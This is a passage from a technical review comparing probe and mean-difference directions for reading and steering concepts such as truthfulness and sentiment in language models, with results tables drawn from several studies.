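The factor $\sigma$ also tends to make the push along the probe direction shorter for the same $\alpha$, because activations usually vary less along that direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example with equal classes, the push along the Fisher discriminant would be 36% shorter than the push along Δμ. Tuning $\alpha$ separately for each direction should compensate for most of this difference.

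The size of the gap is also uncertain because scores varied between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the "true and informative" score was 0.011 for the probe and 0.050 for the mean difference. These are probably fractions, which would make them 1.1 and 5.0 percentage points, compared with a gap of 7.5 points.

To explain the probe's result, Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because each probe had more than 2,000 examples and the activation of a single head has relatively few dimensions.

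### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark estimated directions from one kind of statement and tested them on another. Each test prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for the model to label. To find where to intervene, they copied activations from a run with a true statement into a run with a false one and checked how the answer changed. Part of the effect came from activations at the end of the statement and its final punctuation, so they added or subtracted the direction there.

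The scores use the scale described earlier, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch.

| Statements used to estimate the direction | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
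| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
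| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, so classification accuracy can't explain the differences in steering. Most of the mean difference's advantage comes from the smaller model. Over the four sets of true and false statements, the average score in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.72 for the mean difference and 0.24 for the logistic probe. In LLaMA-2-70B, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. Both directions almost perfectly made the larger model treat true statements as false, so they could differ noticeably only in making it treat false statements as true, where the mean difference averaged 0.68 and the probe 0.58.

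These interventions almost certainly used the plain mean difference, Δμ, rather than the whitened version, which is the Fisher discriminant. Marks and Tegmark whiten Δμ only when classifying new statements from the dataset they trained on, and use plain Δμ for other datasets. They don't state which version they used for steering, but they call the steering direction a difference in means, and the test statements came from another dataset.

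They scaled each push so that, according to the probe in question, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, that push is Δμ itself. For a logistic probe with unit weight vector $w$, it is

$$(w^\top\Delta\mu)\,w$$

whose length is $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$ times the cosine between $w$ and Δμ. The logistic push is therefore always the shorter one unless the two directions coincide. At an angle of 60 degrees it is half as long, and its component along Δμ is only a quarter of Δμ's length. Some of the logistic probe's weakness in the 13B model could come from this scaling. The experiment included no measure of side effects that would help to separate a better direction from a longer push.

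The data on cities were close to matched pairs, since every city appeared in one true and one false statement. The countries in the false statements were drawn in proportion to how often they appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. We would expect a good mean difference from data this well balanced.

The last two rows of the table show why a high score on this test doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. The directions in those rows come from text with no factual claims, ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. In the 13B model, the mean difference between these two kinds of text scored 0.70 and 0.54, a higher average than that of any logistic truth direction. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so steering towards "probable" can look like steering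 towards "true".

### AxBench

Experiments on truth alone could not show how the estimators compare in general. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took short concept descriptions from a sparse autoencoder's labels and had GPT-4o-mini write training texts for each concept.

Wu and colleagues test how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The method scores each token by projecting its activation onto the direction. They then combine the token scores into one score per text and compute the AUROC. The test set includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept, but in a different sense.

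To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the score zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

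| Method | Test | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean difference | Detection | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | Detection | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Prompting | Detection | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Prompting | Steering | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT finetuning | Steering | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
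| Full finetuning | Steering | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA finetuning | Steering | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Class mean difference | Steering | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | Steering | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high on steering. This is the clearest large-scale evidence that directions with similar detection performance can differ in how well they steer.

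Neither direction steers well, though. The smallest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three quarters of the answers steered with the mean difference failed completely on one of the three ratings. For the probe it was at least nine in ten. Simply asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than either, and so did every kind of finetuning. (LoRA and LoReFT are cheaper forms of finetuning, which train a small add-on to the weights or to the activations. Full finetuning covered only 20 concepts.)

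Adding a single vector can do better than this. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the training texts, and it averaged 0.543. But a supervised steering vector, trained only to make the texts more probable, averaged 0.026, so training on the output doesn't guarantee good steering.

The training texts have a confound that no estimator could remove. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive texts, while the negative texts are the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions. Authorship therefore matches the label in every training text, as length did in the extreme case of the earlier example. Both directions probably contain some of the difference between the two models' styles. Vocabulary also predicts the label well, since a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

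Noisy labels also handicapped the probe. It was trained on individual tokens, and every token in a positive text was labeled positive, including words such as "the" that have nothing to do with the concept. The mean difference averages over the same tokens, however.

The steering strengths were not equal, but each method could use whatever strength suited it, and steering that ruined the text lost points for fluency or for ignoring the instruction. Unequal tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap here than in the TruthfulQA study.

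In the same year, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, by Im and Li, combined a theoretical framework with tests on multiple-choice questions and open-ended generation, and found that some methods were better than others. Using both formats is sensible. In the TruthfulQA study, the mean difference raised the share of true free-form answers by 13.5 points but multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.1, so a multiple-choice test alone would have made the two directions look much more alike. Im and Li's idealised case, described earlier, gives a reason to prefer the mean difference to a principal component, but not the same reason to prefer it to a probe.

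### Correctness in a small reasoning model

Two studies from October 2026 further examined why a direction that is good for reading out a concept may fail to steer a model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction to help a model reason correctly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step, including where it abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier state.

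Every step of the puzzle can be labelled exactly for correctness. One label records whether the target is still reachable from the current state without going back, and the other records whether the finished solution is correct. For each label, Nwadike and colleagues trained linear classifiers and computed class mean differences at many token positions and in every part of the model. For correct final answers, they also optimised a vector directly to maximise the probability of a valid answer when the vector was added. They scaled all the vectors to length 1 so that differences in length would not affect the comparison.

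The classifiers could predict early in the trace whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Prediction is easier late in the trace because the model has already done most of the reasoning that determines the answer. The mean difference was generally more stable than the probe from one token position to the next, consistent with the resampling results. However, none of the directions, including the directly optimised one, consistently improved the model's reasoning.

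The last failure is the most informative. If only the probe had failed, the choice of estimator might explain it. Because a vector trained on the desired outcome also failed, it seems more likely that no fixed vector produces that outcome in this model, although the optimisation might have missed one that does.

A plausible reason is that a direction for "on the right track" contains no information about which numbers to combine. For example, one way to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 is to multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. Pushing a dead-end state towards "reachable" could also hurt, if it made the model less likely to backtrack. The result doesn't rule out improving reasoning indirectly, because it comes from one task in a tiny model, and researchers have used steering to change behaviours such as backtracking in larger models.

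### Probes restricted to effective directions

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied cases where steering does work and asked what limits it. They measured the expression of a concept as the total probability of next tokens associated with it. For a small push along $v$, the change in that probability is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

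Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities $p$. This splits the gradient argument from earlier into parts that can be measured separately:

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the push changes the output in any way at all.
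- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(r)$, is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have total probability $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 at $q=0.5$ but only 0.1 at $q=0.01$.
- **Alignment**, the correlation, is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

Shafran and Geva steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with mean differences. They compared contexts in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. The steering effect was 84% smaller in low-capacity contexts and 95% smaller in low-responsiveness contexts, and in low-alignment contexts steering could suppress the concept. They also computed the best local direction for the same concept in different contexts. In most models, these directions had pairwise cosines below 0.2, which limits how well any fixed vector can steer across contexts, whichever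 estimator produces it.

At equal length, the mean difference had 26.4% more capacity than a logistic probe, and both had more than a random direction. The divergence in the model's predictions grows with the square of capacity, so a mean-difference push would cause about 1.6 times as much divergence as a probe push of the same length. Comparing the two at equal length therefore gives the mean difference an advantage, which comparing them at equal divergence would remove.

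To remedy the low capacity of probes, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the largest average downstream effect over the training texts. They trained the probe within the span of these directions, projecting its weights back onto that space after every training step. They call the result a causal probe.

To test it, they steered continuations of 16 neutral openings and had a language model rate each continuation for concept and fluency, again combining the ratings with a harmonic mean. They chose the steering strength on some openings and scored it on others. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

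So a probe can lose a little accuracy but steer much better, which fits the idea that it puts weight on features that predict the label but have little influence on later layers. Part of the improvement may come simply from fitting 128 coordinates instead of several thousand, which limits the probe much as a strong penalty does and might reduce noise whatever the 128 directions are.

The causal probe often steered only about as well as the plain mean difference, so the extra work of computing derivatives through the rest of the network is hard to justify for steering alone. Wanting a single vector for both detection and steering is a better reason to use the causal probe.

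The data were better balanced than in AxBench. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the positive and the neutral texts as continuations of the same 304 openings, so the classes should not differ in author or opening. The mean difference on such texts is close to a matched-pair difference, although nobody edited one text to make the other.

### Output alignment as a predictor of steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict whether a concept can be steered that needs no trained probe. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next token already ranks first.

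Billa used 24 simple concepts, such as the continent of a place or whether a number is odd, each with two answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each concept, he took the difference between the two answers' mean activations and added it to the activations for prompts with one of the answers. The highest logit-lens accuracy across layers predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

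At one extreme, the logit lens reached about 70% accuracy for continents, and steering in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. At the other extreme, the logit lens stayed below 5% accuracy for concepts about odd and even numbers, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

Being able to recover the answer from a layer did not guarantee that steering would work there. For five broader concepts, such as arithmetic and word opposites, Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as days of the week, the network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens was never right before layer 18. Adding the mean difference for sequences had no effect at layer 13 but had an effect of 1.31 per unit of divergence on unrelated prompts at layer 24.

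Part of this correlation arises almost by construction, because the outcome is the probability of a particular next token, and near the end of the network the logit lens measures nearly the same thing. Depth also contributes, since both logit-lens accuracy and steering improve in later layers. After controlling for layer, the correlation across layers for the five broader concepts fell to 0.51, which is still substantial.

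The measure also needed carefully controlled concepts. Across the five broader concepts, which differ in their prompts and numbers of answers, the correlation between concepts was only 0.18 and not significant. It is less clear how to apply the check to honesty or refusal, where no single token is the correct answer. In Billa's demonstration with refusal, steering worked at the middle layer, and he justifies choosing that layer by how well the two classes separate there.

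### Probe type, push size and pairing

Four of these studies steered with both a probe and a mean difference and found that one did better. The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect which method does better.

| Study | Probe | Size of the push | Side effects | Relation between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Logistic, one per attention head | Scaled by the spread along the direction, then tuned | Measured, but 4.5 times larger for the mean difference | Several true and false answers to each question |
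| Marks and Tegmark | Logistic | Scaled by each probe's own score, so shorter for the logistic probe | Not measured | One true and one false statement per city in the main dataset |
| Wu and colleagues | Logistic, trained on tokens | Tuned for each concept | Count against the score | Unpaired, with different authors |
| Shafran and Geva | Logistic, trained on tokens, with and without the restriction | Tuned on separate openings | Loss of fluency counts against the score | Same openings and same author |

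None of the four experiments compared the directions with side effects held equal. The two that included text quality in the score come closest, and both favour the mean difference over an ordinary probe. This advantage appears with both well-balanced and badly confounded data, so pairing can't fully explain it.

None of them tested a true ridge probe either. All four used logistic regression, and the reasoning study used a linear classifier. Among the studies discussed so far, only those by Emneby and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker used ridge directions for steering.

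The penalty may matter more than the choice between squared error and logistic loss. Wu and colleagues give a loss with no penalty term for their probe. Marks and Tegmark explain the weakness of logistic regression by its convergence to the maximum-margin direction, which is the limit as the penalty goes to zero. On unstandardised features, a strong enough penalty would have turned any of these probes towards Δμ and closed the gap in steering performance. The comparisons therefore show only that a lightly penalised logistic probe tends to steer worse than the mean difference.

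## Steering along the whole range from ridge probe to mean difference

The comparisons so far set one probe against one mean difference, so they can't show which direction between the two is best for reading or for steering. Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering at 14 points along the path from the probe to the mean difference, and compared the points at an equal side effect. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they tested, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading.

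Sadeghi and Becker's directions are the regularised discriminants $w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which they compute from the class means and the covariance without fitting a regression. One can infer from the algebra of the ridge path that their study also tests ridge probes across the range of penalties, and this inference looks safe as long as the activations are not standardised. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2010) also reports a general relationship between the two methods. Sadeghi and Becker restrict their claims to this closed-form family and do not extend them to trained probes, though the trained probes they discuss are logistic.

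### Fourteen directions at one side effect

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They took the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer a little under halfway through the model. For truthfulness, each text is a TruthfulQA question followed by one of its listed answers. They estimated the directions from 2,944 answers to 408 questions and tested them on the other 409 questions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive, and again kept half for testing.

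The sweep used 13 penalties λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the one before, with the mean difference Δμ as the end point. Here τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, so at λ = τ the measured covariance and the penalty carry equal weight.

In regression software that sums the squared errors over these 2,944 examples, λ = τ corresponds to a penalty of about 30 in the Llama model and between 12 million and 21 million in the Gemma model. A search over penalties from 0.01 to 1,000 would not reach 100τ in Llama and would stay far below τ in Gemma.

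To steer, they added $a\lVert h\rVert w_\lambda$ to the activation, so the strength $a$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. For truthfulness, they recorded the change in a margin, the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and recorded the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

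Neither measure is an accuracy score. If steering moves the margin from −3 to −2.5, the model still scores the false answer higher than the true one. Steering with the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.33 to 0.60 nats on average, but Sadeghi and Becker don't report how many answers changed.

They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they set the budget to the divergence that Δμ causes at a strength of 0.1 (0.01 in Gemma, which reacts far more to a push of the same relative length). They steered with each direction at six strengths and estimated its effect at the budget by interpolating against the square root of the divergence, since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength.

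The budgets are only 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. The mean difference in the TruthfulQA study by Li and colleagues caused a divergence of 0.27 on web text, roughly 100 to 200 times as much. When Sadeghi and Becker reread their curves at a quarter to four times the budget, the best steering direction still lay at 3τ or beyond in all six combinations of model and concept. That check has no error bars, and it doesn't cover the strengths people usually use to change the text visibly.

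### Where reading and steering peak

For each curve, they marked the best penalty and every other penalty whose result was within one standard error of the best result. The last column of the table compares Δμ with the best direction on the path, which they chose using one half of the test data and scored on the other.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Reads best at | Steers best at | Effect at τ, relative to Δμ | Effect of the chosen direction, relative to Δμ |
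|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

The reading range and the steering range don't overlap in any row. Reading gets worse towards the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ, while steering peaks between 10τ and 316τ.

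How much the choice of direction matters for steering depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at τ is very good for reading the concept but has only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ, and no direction on the path clearly steers better than Δμ. The closest case is Qwen, where the gain of 9.6% was just below the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. For sentiment, the best probe steers about as well as Δμ (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction beats Δμ by 27% to 56%.

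Researchers usually choose the penalty λ by searching on held-out labels. Here, that search would pick a value close to τ, which is roughly 10 to 300 times too small for steering.

Gemma has the widest gap between reading and steering. Its Δμ steers the model but reads barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that carries neither concept. Noise along such a component would ruin the ranking of texts, but steering along it would have little effect. A moderate penalty shrinks the components along which activations vary a lot, which fits the finding that Gemma's best steering directions are at 10τ to 32τ rather than at Δμ.

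### The prediction from cosines

Why should a good probe be a weak push? The theory section introduced the rule that only the component along Δμ counts. At an equal side effect it becomes

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)}\;\approx\;\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta\mu)$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which the direction uses up the budget. The prediction needs the cosines, the side-effect curves and a single steering measurement, the one for Δμ.

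At the probe end, the directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. They disturb neutral text a bit less, so the budget allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this doesn't make up for the angle. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as strong, the predicted effect is 38% of Δμ's.

The same formula helps to explain how an intermediate direction can steer better than Δμ. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, the formula predicts 1.19 times the effect of Δμ, and the measured effect was 1.51 times. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the budget must have allowed a push at least 1.19 times as hard as along Δμ. Part of the advantage therefore comes from a smaller side effect per unit of length. At equal length, the measured effect would be at most 1.27 times that of Δμ.

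### Matching the probe texts to the steering prompts

In the main runs, the texts used for estimation differ from the prompts used for steering. The truthfulness prompts begin with an instruction that the probe texts lack. The sentiment directions come from the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt has 24 words and a closing phrase. A gap between reading and steering could therefore come from the difference in texts.

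So Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts. For truthfulness they dropped the instruction, and for sentiment they estimated the directions from the steering prompts.

| Concept | Model | Reads best at | Steers best at | Effect at τ, relative to Δμ | Effect of the chosen direction, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
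| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ–3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 32τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 3τ | 10τ–Δμ | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering is still closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading is. On sentiment, however, the gain from an intermediate direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and falls from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

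If the effect grows with the square root of the divergence, matching made the sentiment Δμ about 1.7 times as effective in Llama and 1.1 times as effective in Gemma at an equal side effect, but only 0.8 times as effective in Qwen. The intermediate direction lost its lead in Llama and Gemma, the two models where Δμ improved, so much of its original gain may have arisen because Δμ was estimated on the wrong texts. A researcher who can estimate the mean difference on the prompts to be steered would then have less reason to tune λ.

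On sentiment, the effect at τ dropped to between 22% and 54% of the effect of Δμ. A tuned probe is less weak than this, because with matched texts the penalty that gave the best reading also rose, to as much as 32τ in Llama.

Truthfulness in Gemma is the exception. There the direction at τ, which is among the best for reading, steers 1.30 times as strongly as Δμ. In a control without the instruction, the effect of Δμ fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, while that of the direction at τ fell much less, from about 0.36 to about 0.25. Sadeghi and Becker therefore attribute the high ratios in this row to a weak Δμ rather than a strong alternative. That seems right, but a weak Δμ is still a problem for anyone who chose it as the safe option. The control also replaced a space with a line break between question and answer, so removing the instruction may not be the only cause of the drop.

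### Other layers

A separate sweep covered ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions and the original, unmatched texts. The best steering range lay further towards Δμ in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception is truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ doesn't steer at all. The two ranges overlap in four of the 59, but the decision rule counts these because the steering range ends further along the path. The 60 measurements come from three models and two concepts, and neighbouring layers of one model hold similar activations, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be from 60 independent tests.

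On truthfulness, an intermediate direction beats Δμ at some layers but not others. In Qwen, it has no clear advantage at layer 14, where Δμ is strongest, but at layer 20 the direction at 10τ moved the margin by 0.302 nats, compared with 0.125 for Δμ, and at layer 24 by 0.216, compared with 0.093. In the upper layers of Gemma, the direction chosen on one half of the test data moved the margin the wrong way on the other half. The effects there are so small that the choice was probably noise.

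### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. The method in *Spherical Steering* instead rotates the activation towards the target direction and keeps its length. A gate sets how far each activation rotates. In the version that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the gate prevents rotation when the activation already leans towards the target and allows more rotation as the activation leans away.

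Rotation reached the side-effect budget in four of the six combinations. In those four, the best steering range was again closer to Δμ, between 3τ and 32τ. On truthfulness, the best intermediate direction with rotation had 1.73 times the effect of Δμ in Llama and 1.40 times in Qwen, where addition had shown no clear gain.

Those gains are hard to trust because the gate opens by different amounts on neutral text and on the task. For truthfulness in Qwen, the gate's average opening at 10τ was 0.04 on the neutral sentences and 0.16 on the questions, compared with 0.89 and 0.67 for Δμ. A budget set on neutral text therefore allows a much larger intervention on the questions along the intermediate direction. Sadeghi and Becker discount the gains for this reason but still count the test as support for separate optima. The bias is somewhat stronger at 10τ than at τ in Llama and Qwen, so it may also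 have helped move the steering peak away from the probe end. Sadeghi and Becker didn't run an ungated rotation, which would settle the matter.

The problem applies to plain addition too, because Sadeghi and Becker measured its disturbance only on neutral text. They also looked only at the next token, so they would have missed any damage that builds up over a paragraph.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

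If reading and steering call for different kinds of vector, the two should also need different treatment when a researcher moves them between models. Suppose a linear map fitted on ordinary text predicts the activations of model B from those of model A, and a second map goes the other way:

$$h_B\approx M h_A+b,\qquad h_A\approx N h_B+c$$

Adding $\delta$ in model A corresponds to adding $M\delta$ in model B, because the map's constant term cancels. A probe has to give the same text the same score in both models. Substituting $h_A\approx Nh_B+c$ gives $w^\top h_A\approx(N^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top c$, so the probe becomes $N^\top w$ in model B.

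Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 neutral texts for every ordered pair of their three models. Across the 12 combinations of pair and concept, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this share was smaller than the probe's.

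The two percentages aren't really comparable, since AUROC flattens out near 1. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 and Gaussian scores lost a third of the distance between the classes, its AUROC would still be about 0.895, or 84% of the original margin over chance. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes, and by that measure they beat the mean differences in 9 combinations instead of 11.

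Nine of the 12 are inconclusive under the categories Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand. The maps also explain much less of the variance in the concept texts (13% to 47%) than in neutral text (48% to 70%), so the maps' poor fit may explain some of the lost steering. The better transfer of probes is little more than a tendency in three models.

The evidence that each vector needs its own map is stronger. Gemma's Δμ had practically no steering effect when carried into the other two models with the rule for probes, between −0.13 and 0.07 of the effect of the target's own Δμ. With the rule for pushes, it had 0.62 to 0.81 of that effect. The opposite mistake was as harmful. A probe carried into Gemma with the rule for pushes kept between −10% and 17% of its above-chance AUROC.

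A transferred direction can also steer the target model without resembling that model's own direction. The sentiment mean differences transferred to Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, but produced about 70% of its steering effect. This is consistent with most of Gemma's Δμ being irrelevant to sentiment. It also suggests that a steering vector's cosine with another one is an unreliable way to judge it.

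### Steering towards "I don't know"

As an application, Sadeghi and Becker tried to make the models abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions on topics such as film directors and capitals, with a prompt that allows "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and five random samples. The concept, "unknown", is present when none of the six answers is correct.

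They call a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the samples repeat it and confident if at least four do, provided that no correct answer turned up among the six. At an equal side effect, abstention rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Questions | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | Δμ | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors | Best probe on the path | 32 | 28 | 18 |
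| Uncertain errors | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | Δμ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | Δμ | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The probe steers clearly worse than Δμ only in Llama. For every model, cross-validation chose a penalty of 3τ in at least one half of the data, and as high as 32τ in the other. These penalties had already moved the probe some way towards Δμ, which may be why the gap in steering is so small.

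Steering along Δμ seldom corrected a wrong answer. Among wrong answers for which one of the samples had been correct, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These groups contain only 33 to 71 questions. Δμ probably doesn't represent ignorance itself. Abstentions make up 68% to 92% of the examples labelled "unknown", so Δμ mostly separates questions the model would decline from those it would answer correctly.

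Reading and steering can also be combined. Sadeghi and Becker used the probe to pick out doubtful questions and steered along Δμ only on those. For the same loss of correct answers, this turned more uncertain errors into abstentions than steering on every question did: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. A far simpler filter, the entropy of the first answer token, did about as well overall, so the case for using a probe as the filter isn't strong.

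### Style and pairing in the data

Sadeghi and Becker took both their truthfulness directions and their test questions from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and didn't try the directions on other truthfulness data. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a logistic regression reaches an AUROC of 0.731 on pairs of TruthfulQA answers by exploiting style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Every direction on the path could contain some of that difference, and steering towards hedging would also raise the likelihood of the true answers in the test. The gap between the best penalty for reading and the best penalty for steering could survive this confound, but it would then partly concern cautious phrasing rather than truth.

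The study has no separate matched-pair estimator. One could be computed on TruthfulQA by subtracting the average false answer from the average true answer within each question, then averaging over questions. Sadeghi and Becker instead pooled all the answers, so questions with many listed answers count for more and the mix of questions can differ between the classes. The Yelp reviews have no natural pairs. Their Δμ is therefore an ordinary class mean difference on loosely balanced data, and it may contain confounds that careful pairing would remove. Removing them could move the steering peak closer to Δμ or raise the effect of every direction equally. Nobody has yet measured steering along the ridge path on edited pairs with side effects held equal.

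## Experiments that remove the direction from the model

Steering and ablation can give different results for the same direction, because steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to change the model's behaviour and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Two directions that can be used to detect a concept equally well can have very different effects when researchers remove them.

### Sufficiency and necessity

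Suppose a concept raises two coordinates of the activation from 0 to 1, and a later layer produces some behaviour if at least one of them is above 0.5. Raising the first coordinate by 1 is then sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, because the second can trigger it alone. If the later layer instead required both coordinates to be above 0.5, deleting the first would stop the behaviour, but raising it alone from zero would do nothing. A failed ablation therefore can't show that a direction has no influence, and successful steering can't show that the model normally relies on it.

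In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a class mean difference passes both tests. Llama 3.3 70B answered 42 of 100 prompts about conflicting values with a clarifying question and the rest with a proper answer. Using half of the prompts, the researchers took the difference in mean activation at layer 40 between the two kinds of prompt, then steered the model with it on the other half. The strongest steering in one direction raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and the strongest in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. The vectors added at those strengths were about as long as a typical activation, so these results are weak evidence about what normally determines the model's response.

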